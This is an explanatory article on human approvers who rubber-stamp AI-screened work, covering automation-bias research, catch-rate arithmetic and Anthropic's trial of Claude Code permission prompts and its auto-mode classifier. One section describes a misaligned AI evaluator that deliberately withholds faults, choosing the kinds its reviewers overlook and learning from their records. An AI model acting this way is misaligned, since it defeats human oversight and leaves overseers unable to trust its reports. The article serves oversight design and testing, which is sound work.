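# Rubber-stamping by human approvers of AI-screened work

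## How an AI screen and a human sign-off work together

In many workplaces, an AI system now examines work before any person does, whether it is a change to a computer program, a manuscript for a journal or a claim for payment. Often the AI can reject the work but cannot approve it, so a person must approve it and sign their name. Rubber-stamping happens when that person keeps approving work but no longer really checks it, so work goes ahead because the AI flagged no problems. The AI's check is then the only one that can stop bad work, even though the process still formally includes two.

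### The steps

An author, who may be a person or another AI system, submits work. The AI screen, an AI evaluator that may reject work but not approve it, examines every item. If it objects, the item stops or goes back to its author. If it raises no objection (the screen's silence), the item passes to the reviewer, the person who decides whether to approve it. The work goes ahead only with the reviewer's formal approval, called the sign-off.

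When the screen flags nothing, the item may be sound, the screen may have missed a fault, or nobody may have set it up to look for that kind of fault. The reviewer cannot tell which is true from the lack of a flag alone.

Software teams have a similar arrangement for pull requests, which are proposed changes to shared code that someone must approve before they take effect. *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*, a March 2026 product announcement from the AI developer Anthropic, describes a team of AI agents that looks for bugs in nearly every pull request at the company. The agents do not approve changes; "that's still a human call". According to Anthropic's *AI in the PR review loop*, their findings do not block a change by default either, and a code owner must still approve it. The AI fully acts as a screen only if a team arranges for serious findings to stop a change.

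GitHub, a site where programmers store and review code, has a similar setting for reviews. GitHub's *Approving a pull request with required reviews* explains that a request for changes is only informational unless the code repository's rules require reviews. If they do, the change is held until the same reviewer approves it. Repository owners and administrators can still merge a change without an approving review. Anyone running such a step should check who has those rights before assuming that nothing goes ahead without a sign-off.

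*Local AI pre-screening for human triple-blind peer review in health sciences* (Boos, 2026) proposes a screening process for a journal. Three language models each score a manuscript from 1 to 5 on four criteria, including method and statistics. A manuscript that averages at least 3.5 overall, and at least 2 on every criterion, normally goes on to three human reviewers. A weaker one goes back to its authors with the models' comments. If the authors agree in advance, the models can also reject a manuscript outright, which happens when two of the three score it under 3.5 on the same criterion. Only people can accept a paper. The reviewers know that the manuscript passed but don't see its scores, so that they are less likely to rely on the models' judgement. Boos reports no trial of the design, so the paper doesn't show how reviewers would behave under it.

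### Why organisations choose it

The usual argument for letting an AI reject work but leaving approval to a person is that wrong rejections are easier to catch and correct than wrong approvals. When work is wrongly rejected, its author notices and can appeal, repair the work or resubmit it. Wrongly approved work takes effect, and often nobody has reason to look at it again until it does damage.

Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, describe a similar division at the companies that build the most advanced AI. AI systems now do much of the reviewing there, while people keep the go/no-go decisions whose effects would be severe or hard to reverse, such as whether to release a model. They doubt that this division will last. In their account, the volume and speed of AI output force reviewers either to rubber-stamp it or to hand the approval to more AI.

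A person who signs off can also be held accountable for the decision afterwards, which a program cannot. Boos cites guidance for journals from the Committee on Publication Ethics that reviewers and editors must not use generative AI to produce their reports or publication decisions, and the law also requires human oversight for some high-risk uses of AI. The AI screen helps with the volume of work. Anthropic reports that code output per engineer grew by 200% in a year and that reviewers often skimmed its customers' pull requests when a close reading was needed. With AI agents reviewing code, the share of Anthropic's own pull requests that received substantive comments rose from 16% to 54%. Anthropic sells the tool, and the figure counts comments rather than bugs that would otherwise have been missed, but it suggests that the earlier, all-human review was not thorough.

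However, the argument that the screen's mistakes do little harm covers only its wrong rejections. The screen also sometimes fails to flag a faulty item, which does little harm only if the reviewer catches it. Wrong rejections can also do harm. Under Boos's opt-in rule, a manuscript can go back to its author without any human having seen it, so an author whose sound paper is wrongly rejected has to revise it for the models or try again.

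### A worked example

Suppose 10,000 items arrive and 500 of them are faulty, meaning they have a defect for which they should be rejected. The fault rate, or the share of items that are faulty, is 5% before the screen. The screen rejects 450 of the faulty items and, by mistake, 95 of the sound ones.

| | Faulty | Sound | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items that arrive | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |
| Items the screen rejects | 450 | 95 | 545 |
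| Items that reach the reviewer | 50 | 9,405 | 9,455 |

A catch rate is the share of faulty items that a check rejects, so this screen has a catch rate of 90%. It leaves the reviewer 9,455 items, of which 50 are faulty, so the fault rate after the screen is about 0.5%, or one item in 189. The catch rate after the screen measures the reviewer's own performance. It is the share of those 50 faulty items that the reviewer rejects. A reviewer who rejects 20 of them has a catch rate after the screen of 40%, and the other 30 go ahead. The approval rate is the share of all 9,455 items, faulty or not, that the reviewer approves.

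A rubber stamp is a sign-off that the reviewer gives equally often to sound and faulty items. Most commonly, the reviewer approves everything, and all 50 faults go ahead, just as they would with no reviewer. A reviewer who rejects 2% of items at random is also rubber-stamping. That reviewer turns down about 189 of the 9,455 items and looks fairly strict, but stops only one fault on average. A perfect reviewer would approve 9,405 items, or 99.5%, so a high approval rate doesn't by itself show rubber-stamping.

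Once it does not, the AI has the power that the rules withheld from it. The chance that an item goes ahead is the chance that the screen stays silent multiplied by the chance that the reviewer then approves:

chance of going ahead = chance of silence × chance of sign-off

If the approver rubber-stamps, the last factor is the same for every item, so only the screen (or luck) determines which items go ahead. Nobody decided to let the AI approve anything, and whoever set the screen's threshold probably expected a person to check the items afterwards. In Boos's scheme, the middle of the scale, 3, means borderline, and an average of 3.5 is a reasonable bar for earning a human reading. If the reviewers and the editor all rubber-stamped, 3.5 would become the journal's standard for publication, which Boos never proposed.

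Sign-off records do not show whether the approver rubber-stamped the work. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026), a framework for using AI in safety-critical engineering, points out that a recorded human acceptance does not by itself establish that the accepted work is correct.

### Complacency, bias and the errors they produce

The vocabulary for this problem comes largely from aviation, where crews shared the monitoring of aircraft with computers. In the 1990s the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka studied what they named automation bias, in which people let a machine's output replace their own search for evidence. Skitka's 1998 report to NASA, *Automation*, distinguishes two errors that result. In an omission error, someone misses a problem because the machine did not point it out. In a commission error, someone follows a machine's directive or warning without verifying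 it, or despite evidence against it. A reviewer who approves a faulty item because the AI screen did not flag it makes an omission error.

In an experiment reported by Skitka, 80 students flew a simple simulated aircraft, keeping it on target with a joystick while watching gauges and a map. Some had an automated aid that prompted them when a gauge or the map called for a response, and the others had no aid. The aid failed to announce 6 of 100 events. The students who had it knew that it could fail and that their other instruments were always right, but they missed an average of 2.44 of those six events, compared with 0.18 for the students without an aid.

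Two further results keep that finding in proportion. The group with the aid still did better over all 100 events, with 88.67 correct responses against 83.68, so the aid was worth having. And blind faith does not seem to explain the misses: participants guessed that the aid announced about 81% of events, when it announced 94%. They thought less of the machine than it deserved and still missed what it left out. (They made commission errors too, on average 3.92 out of a possible six.)

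Mosier, Skitka and colleagues then tested professional pilots of aircraft with computerised cockpits in flight scenarios where they could make both errors. Telling pilots that they were accountable made no significant difference to their performance. Pilots who reported feeling accountable did double-check the automation more and err less, but this emerged only in a later analysis, and careful pilots may simply be more likely to feel accountable. Either way, the study counts against the idea that a named signatory guarantees a check. When they described their decisions, pilots also tended to "remember" cues that had never been there, so a reviewer's sincere account of what was checked may be wrong.

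Researchers have also studied automation complacency, which means checking an automated system less than its error rate warrants, usually while busy with other tasks. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the experiments on complacency and automation bias and concluded that the two overlap, with attention central to both. Complacency appears when manual tasks compete with the automated one for a person's attention. Both complacency and automation bias affect experts as well as novices. Simple practice does not overcome complacency, and neither training nor instructions prevent automation bias, which occurs in teams as well as individuals.

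Senior reviewers are therefore not a safeguard in themselves, and reviewers will not become less complacent by signing more items. Parasuraman and Manzey tie complacency to competing tasks, so an organisation may be able to reduce it by giving reviewers fewer of them.

Later work suggests that the effect on experts may be smaller than the early experiments imply. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) covers studies of AI systems that give reasons for their output. Four of them found no automation bias, and all four had experts doing tasks from their own field. Where similarly realistic studies did find bias, it was much weaker than elsewhere. Many of the studies with clear bias used paid online workers who had no stake in the answer, and the survey suggests that this lack of incentive may explain much of the bias. The point is fair, but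 it concerns recommendations, which an expert can read and dispute, whereas a screen that flags nothing gives the approver nothing to dispute.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that automation bias persists with new AI tools and appears to vary with the task, the interface and accountability. But its evidence that people overlook what a system fails to flag comes from automated systems that did not use AI.

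### Three situations that are easily confused

People who argue about human oversight of AI often cite evidence from situations that differ in what the reviewer has been told. The reviewer may be checking work that an AI screened without flagging anything, checking work that no AI screened, or signing an AI's adverse finding. Rubber-stamping of AI-screened work refers to the first situation.

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) provides recent evidence from a similar situation. Thirty-six people completed programming tasks with an AI agent that sometimes wrote correct code, sometimes introduced a defect that passed the automatic checks, and sometimes introduced one that failed them. Participants readily identified the faulty code when the checks failed, but often missed the defects that passed, while feeling highly confident. Many had checked the code themselves,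 but with generic checks that could not have exposed the defect. The automatic checks were not an AI evaluator, however. A failed check also alerts people to a problem, so part of the gap may only show that hidden defects are harder to find. Skitka's older experiment is less open to this explanation because both groups faced the same events.

People can rubber-stamp an AI's work even when no screen has checked it first. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding tool, which used to ask by default for permission to run individual commands, approved 97% of these requests, although they rejected 39% of the plans that the tool put to them. In a test with 1,053 paid professionals, one request in each session was swapped for a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the testers refused it. Anthropic published the figures to justify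 replacing the requests with an automatic check, and the testers were not working on their own projects. Even so, the results are poor enough that an organisation that finds its reviewers rubber-stamping should not assume that the screen is the cause, or that switching it off would make them check properly again. Such figures cannot measure how much worse the problem gets when a screen has raised no concerns.

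When a person signs off on an AI's adverse finding, the AI has already objected, and the person confirms or overturns the objection. Some monitoring works this way. Pistillo and colleagues report that Anthropic's automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 records of AI activity a week, of which people read about 50. The danger here is a commission error, in which the person confirms a mistaken finding. Much of the research on automation bias measures only this kind of error. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), which compares West Point with the general public, counted participants as biased if they followed incorrect AI advice. The study acknowledges that its design could not capture omission errors.

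Research of this sort can show how readily people defer to a verdict they can see, and whether they will contradict a machine at all. It should not substitute for evidence about how people respond when a machine raises no alarm. Psychologists distinguish the two responses, calling it compliance when people act on an alarm and reliance when they act on the absence of one. The consequences also differ. Someone whose claim an official wrongly refuses on an AI's advice generally learns of the refusal and can complain, whereas no one is notified when a reviewer approves work with a fault that the screen missed.

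## Calculating what the human check adds after the screen

A few rates are enough to calculate how much a reviewer adds to an AI screen. The arithmetic is short, but the rates are hard to get right, because a rate measured for the reviewer alone usually doesn't hold for the faults the screen misses.

### Faults that remain and approvals that are sound

A fault goes ahead only if both checks miss it:

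faults remaining = items × fault rate × (1 − screen's catch rate) × (1 − catch rate after the screen)

In the example of 10,000 items, the first three factors give 10,000 × 0.05 × 0.10 = 50 faults that reach the reviewer. The last factor determines how many of those 50 go ahead. The chance that an approved item is sound is then:

chance that an approved item is sound = sound items approved ÷ (sound items approved + faults remaining)

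The screen passed 9,405 sound items. If the reviewer approves all of them, the results are as follows.

| Faults the reviewer catches | Faults that go ahead | Items approved | Chance that an approved item is sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 9,455 | 99.47% |
| Half | 25 | 9,430 | 99.73% |
| All | 0 | 9,405 | 100% |

The last column hardly changes because the screen has already made faults rare. An organisation that judges its process by the share of approved work that is sound would barely notice the difference between a rubber stamp and a perfect reviewer. The number of faults that get approved is a more useful measure, especially with a cost attached. If a fault costs an average of $10,000 to fix, a perfect reviewer saves $500,000, or about $53 for each of the 9,455 items reviewed. A reviewer who catches half the faults saves about $26 an item, and one who catches none saves nothing,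 however long each review takes.

Real reviewers also reject some sound items. A reviewer who catches half the faulty items and wrongly rejects 1% of the sound ones turns away 94 sound items to stop 25 faulty ones. The chance that an approved item is sound stays at 99.73%.

### The test for added information

The same calculation in odds shows when a sign-off changes anything:

odds that an approved item is sound = odds that a passed item is sound × (1 − share of sound items rejected) ÷ (1 − catch rate after the screen)

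The screen passes 9,405 sound items and 50 faulty ones, so the odds that a passed item is sound are about 188 to 1. A reviewer who catches half the faults and rejects nothing sound doubles the odds to 376 to 1. A rubber stamp approves sound and faulty items at the same rate, so the odds stay at 188 to 1. A sign-off therefore adds information only if the reviewer rejects faulty items at a higher rate than sound ones among those the screen passed. The catch rate alone is not enough to establish this, because even random rejections stop some faults.

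Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, report both rates. Eighty volunteers judged requests from an AI agent, half of which broke the user's instructions. The 20 volunteers who saw an ordinary approval prompt, with only a short description of the action, refused 45% of the unsafe requests and 8.3% of the legitimate ones. They passed the test because their approval raised the chance that a request was safe from 50% to 62.5%.

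Those volunteers checked items that no AI had screened, and they saw far more faults than a reviewer would after a screen. If their two rates still applied to the 9,455 items, the reviewer would stop 22 or 23 faults and reject about 784 sound items, roughly 35 for every fault caught. The reviewer would add information, but whether the check is worthwhile depends on how much harm a wrong rejection does.

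A reviewer who is less accurate than the machine can also add useful information. Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023) built a statistical test for this in *Auditing for Human Expertise*. They pair cases with nearly identical algorithm inputs, randomly swap the expert's decisions within each pair, and repeat this many times. If the real decisions fit the outcomes better than almost all the shuffled ones, the expert was using information the algorithm didn't have. They applied the test to emergency doctors deciding whether to admit patients with gastrointestinal bleeding. The doctors' decisions contained information missing from a standard risk score, even though the score was arguably more accurate.

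Many screens score items and pass everything above a threshold. Reviewers who see the scores and reject the items that only just passed will reject faulty items more often than sound ones, even though they add nothing to what the scores already showed. Comparing faulty and sound items with similar scores removes that effect, so the pairing matters for sign-offs too. With or without it, the calculation requires knowing which approved items were faulty. Ordinary records seldom show this, which is one reason for planting known faults.

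### Why two catch rates cannot be multiplied

Multiplying the separately measured miss rates of the screen and the reviewer assumes that the faults the screen misses are no harder for a person to catch than the rest. The screen misses 10% of faults. Suppose the reviewer, working without a screen, misses 40%. Under that assumption, the two together should miss 4%, or 20 of the 500 faults.

Suppose instead that 400 of the faults are easy and 100 are hard, for the screen and the reviewer alike.

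| | Easy faults | Hard faults | All faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrive | 400 | 100 | 500 |
| Reviewer would catch with no screen | 280 (70%) | 20 (20%) | 300 (60%) |
| Screen misses | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| Reviewer catches after the screen | 7 | 8 | 15 (30%) |
| Go ahead | 3 | 32 | 35 |

The reviewer's catch rate has halved, from 60% to 30%, because the screen has removed most of the easy faults. The reviewer is exactly as good as before at catching each kind of fault, but 35 faults go ahead instead of 20.

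Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003), in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, give the general formula, for a person and a computer tool that both look for signs of cancer in breast X-rays:

chance that both miss = machine's miss rate × person's miss rate + covariance

The covariance measures how much the two miss rates rise and fall together across kinds of case. In the table it is 3 percentage points. Adding this to the 4% from multiplication gives 7% of 500, or 35 missed faults. When the covariance is negative, the person is strong where the machine is weak, and the pair misses fewer faults than multiplication predicts. Byun and Wilder (2026) show in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* that negatively correlated errors allow a decision maker to guarantee a gain from using the AI's predictions.

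This formula still assumes that the person works the same way with or without the machine. Strigini and colleagues doubted this, and proposed using the person's miss rate on the cases the machine had missed, measured with the machine in use. One minus that figure is the catch rate after the screen. Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009) explain in *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?* that people using the machine may search less, or want stronger evidence before raising an alarm that it has not raised. The effect differs between people and between kinds of case, so a single correction factor won't fix a rate measured without the machine.

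In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise an AI agent through the same simulated day, in which it tried seven actions nobody had requested. Some participants reviewed every action individually. Others first wrote rules for what to allow, forbid or ask about, and mostly chose "ask". Of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead under the rules, people had approved 133. Participants with rules approved the seven actions more often than those who reviewed every action individually. The rules were not an AI screen, but the result suggests that an approval rate measured in one set-up may not hold in another.

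The overlap between human and machine misses has to be measured for each task. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) describes a classic software experiment in which 27 independently written versions of a program each went through a million tests. The versions failed together substantially more often than they would have if their failures were independent, and a likely reason is that some inputs are hard for any design. The paper proposes that hospitals sort cases into four groups before they adopt an AI tool: both right, only the doctor wrong, only the AI wrong, and both wrong. In its invented example of 1,000 cases, the doctor is wrong in 9.5% and the AI in 7.5%. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in 0.71% of cases, but both are wrong in 1.5%, about twice as many.

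Such an audit needs many cases. Amoei and colleagues suggest rejecting a tool if shared errors exceed 1.2 times the rate expected if errors were independent, and treating the audit as inconclusive if its margin of error includes that limit. At the example's error rates, a pair with independent errors would pass only 3% of audits of 1,000 cases and 60% of audits of 20,000.

In practice, the overlap in errors varies widely. In *AI for interpreting screening mammograms*, Jiang, Gandomkar and colleagues (2024) tested two AI models on cancers that two radiologists had both missed but that experts could later see on the same images. The models caught 83% and 80% of these, against 90% and 87% of the cancers the radiologists had detected, so the missed cancers were only slightly harder for the models. *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026) compared people and four AI models at spotting synthetic legal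 evidence in 999 images. The models tended to be right and wrong on the same images, with correlations of 0.66 to 0.84 (1 would be complete agreement), while people's correlations with the models were only 0.26 to 0.34. On that task, a person would probably catch more of one model's mistakes than an equally accurate second model would.

Human reviewers can catch some faults that AI reviewers miss, but only if they review the work. Yang, He and Zhou (2026), in *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch*, studied changes to the text files that tell AI coding agents how to behave in a project. Three AI reviewers raised only 1.3% to 3.9% of the concerns that human reviewers had raised, which were often about whether an instruction was true, current or needed. The researchers built the test from those human concerns, so it doesn't measure what people missed. About 72% of the changes had received no substantive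 review from anyone.

*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) reports that AI judges of clinical notes are especially prone to miss what a note leaves out. It cites a study of AI-drafted messages to patients in which doctors caught omissions about as often as other errors. A doctor checking notes after such a screen might therefore catch the omissions it missed at close to their usual rate. But the doctors in the study caught only a quarter to a third of either kind of error, so most of those omissions would still get through.

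The screen and the human reviewer can also miss the same problems because neither has the relevant evidence. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), which examined reports of AI agents mishandling files, notes that approval prompts show a command rather than its effects. A command to run a setup script looks routine whatever the script contains. If the screen and the reviewer are both given only that command, a more careful reviewer won't help much.

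### Anthropic's trial of permission prompts

Anthropic's trial of Claude Code, published in August 2026, includes enough counts to calculate an overlap between people and an AI check. The company hired the 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. The dangerous command replaced only the text of one permission prompt in each session, so approving it did no damage.

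Anthropic compared the testers with auto mode, in which a classifier (an automated check built on an AI model) blocks commands that it classifies as irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment. The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts, while the classifier's block rate stayed flat.

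Figures from ordinary use suggest that the testers were not unusually careless. Users approved 97% of permission prompts, close to the 93% reported in an earlier Anthropic engineering post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. A high rate is expected because most commands are safe. Users rejected 39% of plans but only 3% of single commands. This gap is stronger evidence of rubber-stamping, though part of it must arise because a safe plan may still not be what the user wanted.

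People who review one kind of work carefully may still approve another without close review, though. In the survey *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), 61% of the developers who carefully reviewed most or all of their generated code said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions also start with the permission checks switched off, so the 97% covers only the prompts that users still allow to appear.

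The testers added information if they refused unsafe commands more often than safe ones, but Anthropic doesn't report how often they refused safe ones. The nearest comparison is the 3% refusal rate in ordinary use, which comes from different people doing different work. The testers' catch rate of 13.6% is modestly higher than that, and their 5% rate late in a session is barely higher.

Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Of those in which users approved commands by hand, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison also favours the classifier. An AI model graded the sessions, and flagged sessions are not a random sample, but they do come from people's own projects.

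### How much the testers would have added

In auto mode, no person checks the classifier's decisions, but Anthropic reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that testers approved, while testers refused only 6 that it allowed. We can fill in the whole table from these counts and the totals.

| | Tester refused | Tester approved | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
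| Classifier missed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| All | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

Suppose the classifier had been a screen, with the testers reviewing whatever it passed. It missed 116 commands. If the testers' misses had been independent of the classifier's, the testers would have caught 13.6% of those, or about 16. They caught 6, or 5.2%, compared with 14.6% of the commands the classifier blocked. Adding the human check would have raised the total caught from 937 to 943, or from 89.0% to 89.6%.

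The 5.2% is based on only six commands, so its 95% confidence interval is wide, from roughly 2% to 11%, or about 3 to 13 of the 116 commands. The whole range is below 13.6%, so the misses appear to overlap. However, the interval treats every command as a separate test, and Anthropic doesn't say how many different commands it used. If there were only a few, one awkward command could account for many of the shared misses, and the true uncertainty would be larger.

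This overlap would look mild by the ratio that Amoei and colleagues use. Both checks missed 110 commands where independence predicts about 100, a ratio of 1.1, which is below their suggested limit of 1.2. When people miss most faults anyway, the number of shared misses cannot rise much, even though the people's contribution has shrunk by about two thirds. The catch rate after the screen is therefore a better measure for a sign-off step.

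The trial has several limits, which could bias its result in different directions. No AI screen came before the testers, so the 5.2% is what they would have added after a screen only if the screen didn't change their behaviour. They might have been less careful if they had known that a machine had already passed each command. On the other hand, the code was not theirs, so they had nothing to lose if a command damaged it. Anthropic was also defending its switch to the classifier, and it chose clearly dangerous commands for the test.

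Owners of a project may know things that hired testers can't. Anthropic's earlier post tested the classifier on 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what a user authorised, and it missed 17%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented to it. The person who gave the instruction is well placed to correct that mistake. Anthropic says in the same post that auto mode is "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review" on high-stakes infrastructure. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent test on deliberately ambiguous tasks, found a significantly higher miss rate than Anthropic had reported, particularly because the classifier did not monitor file edits. A person who checked those edits could add far more than 5.2%.

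Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so we can't tell whether about one tester in seven reads every prompt properly or all of them read about one prompt in seven. The fall during sessions shows that attention varies over time, but it doesn't rule out large differences between people. An organisation should look at who does its reviewing in the first case, and at how it arranges the work in the second.

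### When the screen stays silent on purpose

The figures above describe faults that a screen misses by accident. A misaligned AI evaluator, one that pursues its own goal against its operators' wishes, could recognise a fault and deliberately not report it. A reviewer's catch rate on accidental misses is weak evidence of how many deliberately unreported faults the reviewer would catch.

A catch rate is an average over a particular mix of faults, so it changes when the mix changes. Strigini and colleagues illustrate this with invented figures for the X-ray tool. If 20% of the cancers in a trial are difficult cases, the reader and the tool together miss 23.5% of cancers. If only 10% are difficult in ordinary practice, they miss 18.9%, although neither the reader nor the tool has changed. When misses are accidental, an organisation can at least estimate the mix and adjust for it, but a misaligned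 evaluator chooses the mix.

In the table of easy and hard faults, the screen accidentally let through 10 easy faults and 40 hard ones, and the reviewer caught 15. If an evaluator blocked all the easy faults and let through 50 hard ones instead, its overall catch rate would still be 90%, but the reviewer would catch only 10. The evaluator could also use a narrower category than "hard". If there is some kind of fault that the reviewer never catches, the evaluator can pass only that kind, and the reviewer will catch none of them, however well they do on other faults. An evaluator that can see which items reviewers send back can learn from that record what they overlook.

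Hossain and colleagues describe a fault that would suit this purpose. A user allows an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file, then asks to send the file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name looks ordinary, so only the earlier steps show that the request is forbidden. Even with a full log of those steps, volunteers approved 29 of 80 such requests, compared with 10 of 40 where the violation was visible in the request itself. The groups are small, but an evaluator choosing a fault to let through would not need a large difference.

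A single deliberate fault might also be enough to do the intended damage. A reviewer who catches 95% of accidental misses greatly reduces the total damage from them, but that figure doesn't limit the chance that the reviewer approves one carefully chosen fault. Collecting more accidental misses makes the 95% estimate more precise but still doesn't limit that chance. A better test uses faults chosen by people who know the reviewer's habits and are trying to get the faults past the reviewer, although the result covers only the tricks those people thought of.

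## What an AI's silence does to the next reviewer

People tend to catch fewer faults when a machine that should have flagged them has not. *Automated Code Review In Practice* (2024), a study of an AI tool that comments on code, quotes a developer who feared that colleagues would overlook problems because "if any other issue exists, the bot would have written it". The developer was guessing, but researchers have tested the idea on radiologists, medical students, programmers and others, and most of the results support it. The size of the effect varies widely and seems to depend partly on how good the machine's alarms are.

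### What silence is worth

*Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (Meyer, 2004) distinguishes compliance, or acting on an alarm, from reliance, or acting on the absence of one.

Each response should depend on a different figure. For compliance it is the predictive value of an alarm, which is the chance that an item is faulty if the screen objects to it. For reliance it is the predictive value of silence, the chance that an item is sound if the screen doesn't object. Bayes' formula gives the second of these from the fault rate and the screen's error rates:

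predictive value of silence = (share of sound items passed × share of items that are sound) ÷ [(share of sound items passed × share of items that are sound) + (share of faulty items passed × fault rate)]

The screen in the example of 10,000 items passes 99% of the sound items and 10% of the faulty ones, and the fault rate before the screen is 5%:

(0.99 × 0.95) ÷ [(0.99 × 0.95) + (0.10 × 0.05)] = 0.9405 ÷ 0.9455 = 99.5%

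The same method gives the predictive value of an alarm:

(0.90 × 0.05) ÷ [(0.90 × 0.05) + (0.01 × 0.95)] = 0.045 ÷ 0.0545 = 82.6%

This screen is right far more often when it passes an item than when it rejects one, but most of its 99.5% predictive value of silence comes from the low fault rate. Since 95% of the items were sound before screening, a screen that never objected would still be right about 95% of them. Reviewers who judge a screen by how rarely its silence proves wrong will rate almost any screen highly.

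Real AI reviewers differ greatly in how much they miss. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran them through leading AI models and two commercial review tools. The best system caught 71 of the errors and the worst caught 30. Suppose each system screened work with a fault rate of 5% and never objected to a sound item. The best system's silence would be right 98.5% of the time and the worst system's 96.4%, although the worst would let through more than twice as many faults. (Litvak didn't measure false alarms, so the true figures would be somewhat lower.)

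In the running example, silence from the screen raises the odds that an item is sound about tenfold, from 19:1 to 188:1. Under the same assumption about false alarms, silence from the best system in Litvak's test would multiply the odds by about 3.4, and silence from the worst by only 1.4.

An AI's silence is also less reliable for some kinds of fault than for others. Together, the systems in Litvak's test caught 93 errors, and the seven that none of them caught were all places where Litvak had deleted information from a paper. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* describes attempts to fix the same weakness in AI judges of clinical notes by changing what the judge checked, how it answered, how many votes it took and how its instructions were worded, and by letting an optimiser rewrite those instructions. None of these changes made the judges usable for detecting omissions in a single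 note. A reviewer could reasonably rely on such a screen to catch mistakes in what a document says, but hardly at all to catch omissions.

It makes sense for a reviewer to spend less effort on items that the screen has passed. If each fault costs $10,000, a perfect check of an unscreened item in the running example is worth $500 on average, while a perfect check of a passed item is worth about $53. The reviewer relies too much on the screen when their effort falls by more than the value of the check does, or when it falls just as much for faults that the screen can't detect.

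### Why well-founded rejections earn trust for silence

In principle, trust in silence should depend only on how often silence is right, not on how often alarms are right. Meyer and two colleagues later tested whether people behave this way. They asked 60 students to look for the digit 3 in blurred images, half of which contained it. In some blocks of trials, a red cue labelled "target" or a green cue labelled "no target" appeared before each image. Participants earned points for correct answers, lost them for wrong ones, and learned after every image whether they had been right.

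For two of the four groups, the green cue was right 90% of the time. The red cue was right 95% of the time for one of these groups and 75% for the other. The researchers measured reliance on the green cue by how much more willing people were to answer "no target" after seeing it than with no cue. The group with the 95% red cue relied on the green cue. The group with the 75% red cue showed no significant reliance, even though its green cue was just as accurate. Response times differed in a similar way.

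We can also calculate each cue's miss rate from the published settings. People put more trust in the silence of the cue that missed slightly more targets, about 10% compared with about 8% for the other.

In the remaining two groups, the researchers varied the accuracy of the green cue instead, and this made no significant difference to how people responded to red. Each group had only 15 people, so the result doesn't rule out an effect. The cue with the better alarms was also more accurate overall, so participants may simply have responded to its general quality. A green "no target" label is also more explicit than silence.

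Participants could also trust a cue too little. All four groups did worse than they would have by always following the cue. On a standard measure of how well someone tells targets from non-targets, the two more accurate cues scored 3.03 on their own, while the people using them averaged 2.33 at best. A reviewer who made the same mistake would second-guess a good screen and turn away sound work for no gain.

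If the main result carries over to sign-offs, reviewers who find a screen's rejections well founded will also trust it when it raises no objection, whether or not they should. Organisations have a reason to tune their screens to avoid wrong rejections, because authors complain about them. A simple way to do this is to make the screen object less readily, which also lets more faults through.

Suppose the team in the running example does this. The screen now wrongly rejects 19 sound items instead of 95, but it catches 400 faults instead of 450. The share of its rejections that are right rises from 83% to 95%. The number of faults that reach the reviewer also doubles, from 50 to 100, which is a reason to check more carefully, but the reviewer may well check less carefully.

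Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, studied the same trade-off with student pilots, who did a steering task while an alarm warned of approaching aircraft. In one experiment the alarm made 10 misses and 10 false alarms in 80 events. In another, it was set to sound more readily and made 4 misses and 16 false alarms. Pilots complied less with the second alarm but steered better, probably because they could leave the traffic display alone while it was silent. The second alarm missed less, so pilots had more reason to trust its silence, whereas Meyer and colleagues changed the alarms and kept the accuracy of silence the same. That difference may explain the apparent conflict with Meyer's result, since here more false alarms went with more reliance.

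Reliance can fall quickly if people see a system miss things. In a 2010 experiment by Gérard and Manzey, cutting the predictive value of silence from 98% to 93% reduced reliance by about a quarter. Compliance fell by as much only when the predictive value of alarms was cut from 90% to 70%. But people in experiments often learn immediately when the machine has missed something. At sign-off, a missed fault may come to light months later or never, while an author who disagrees with a rejection complains straight away. Reviewers therefore hear mostly about a screen's rejections, which they don't handle themselves.

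### Mammograms that the software left unmarked

In breast screening, specialists known as readers examine mammograms (breast X-rays) and decide whether to recall a patient for further tests. Some use computer-aided detection (CAD), software that marks possible cancers. A British trial with 50 readers and 180 cases found no significant average effect of one such program on their accuracy. But the program missed only about 16 of the cancers, too few to show how readers respond to its misses.

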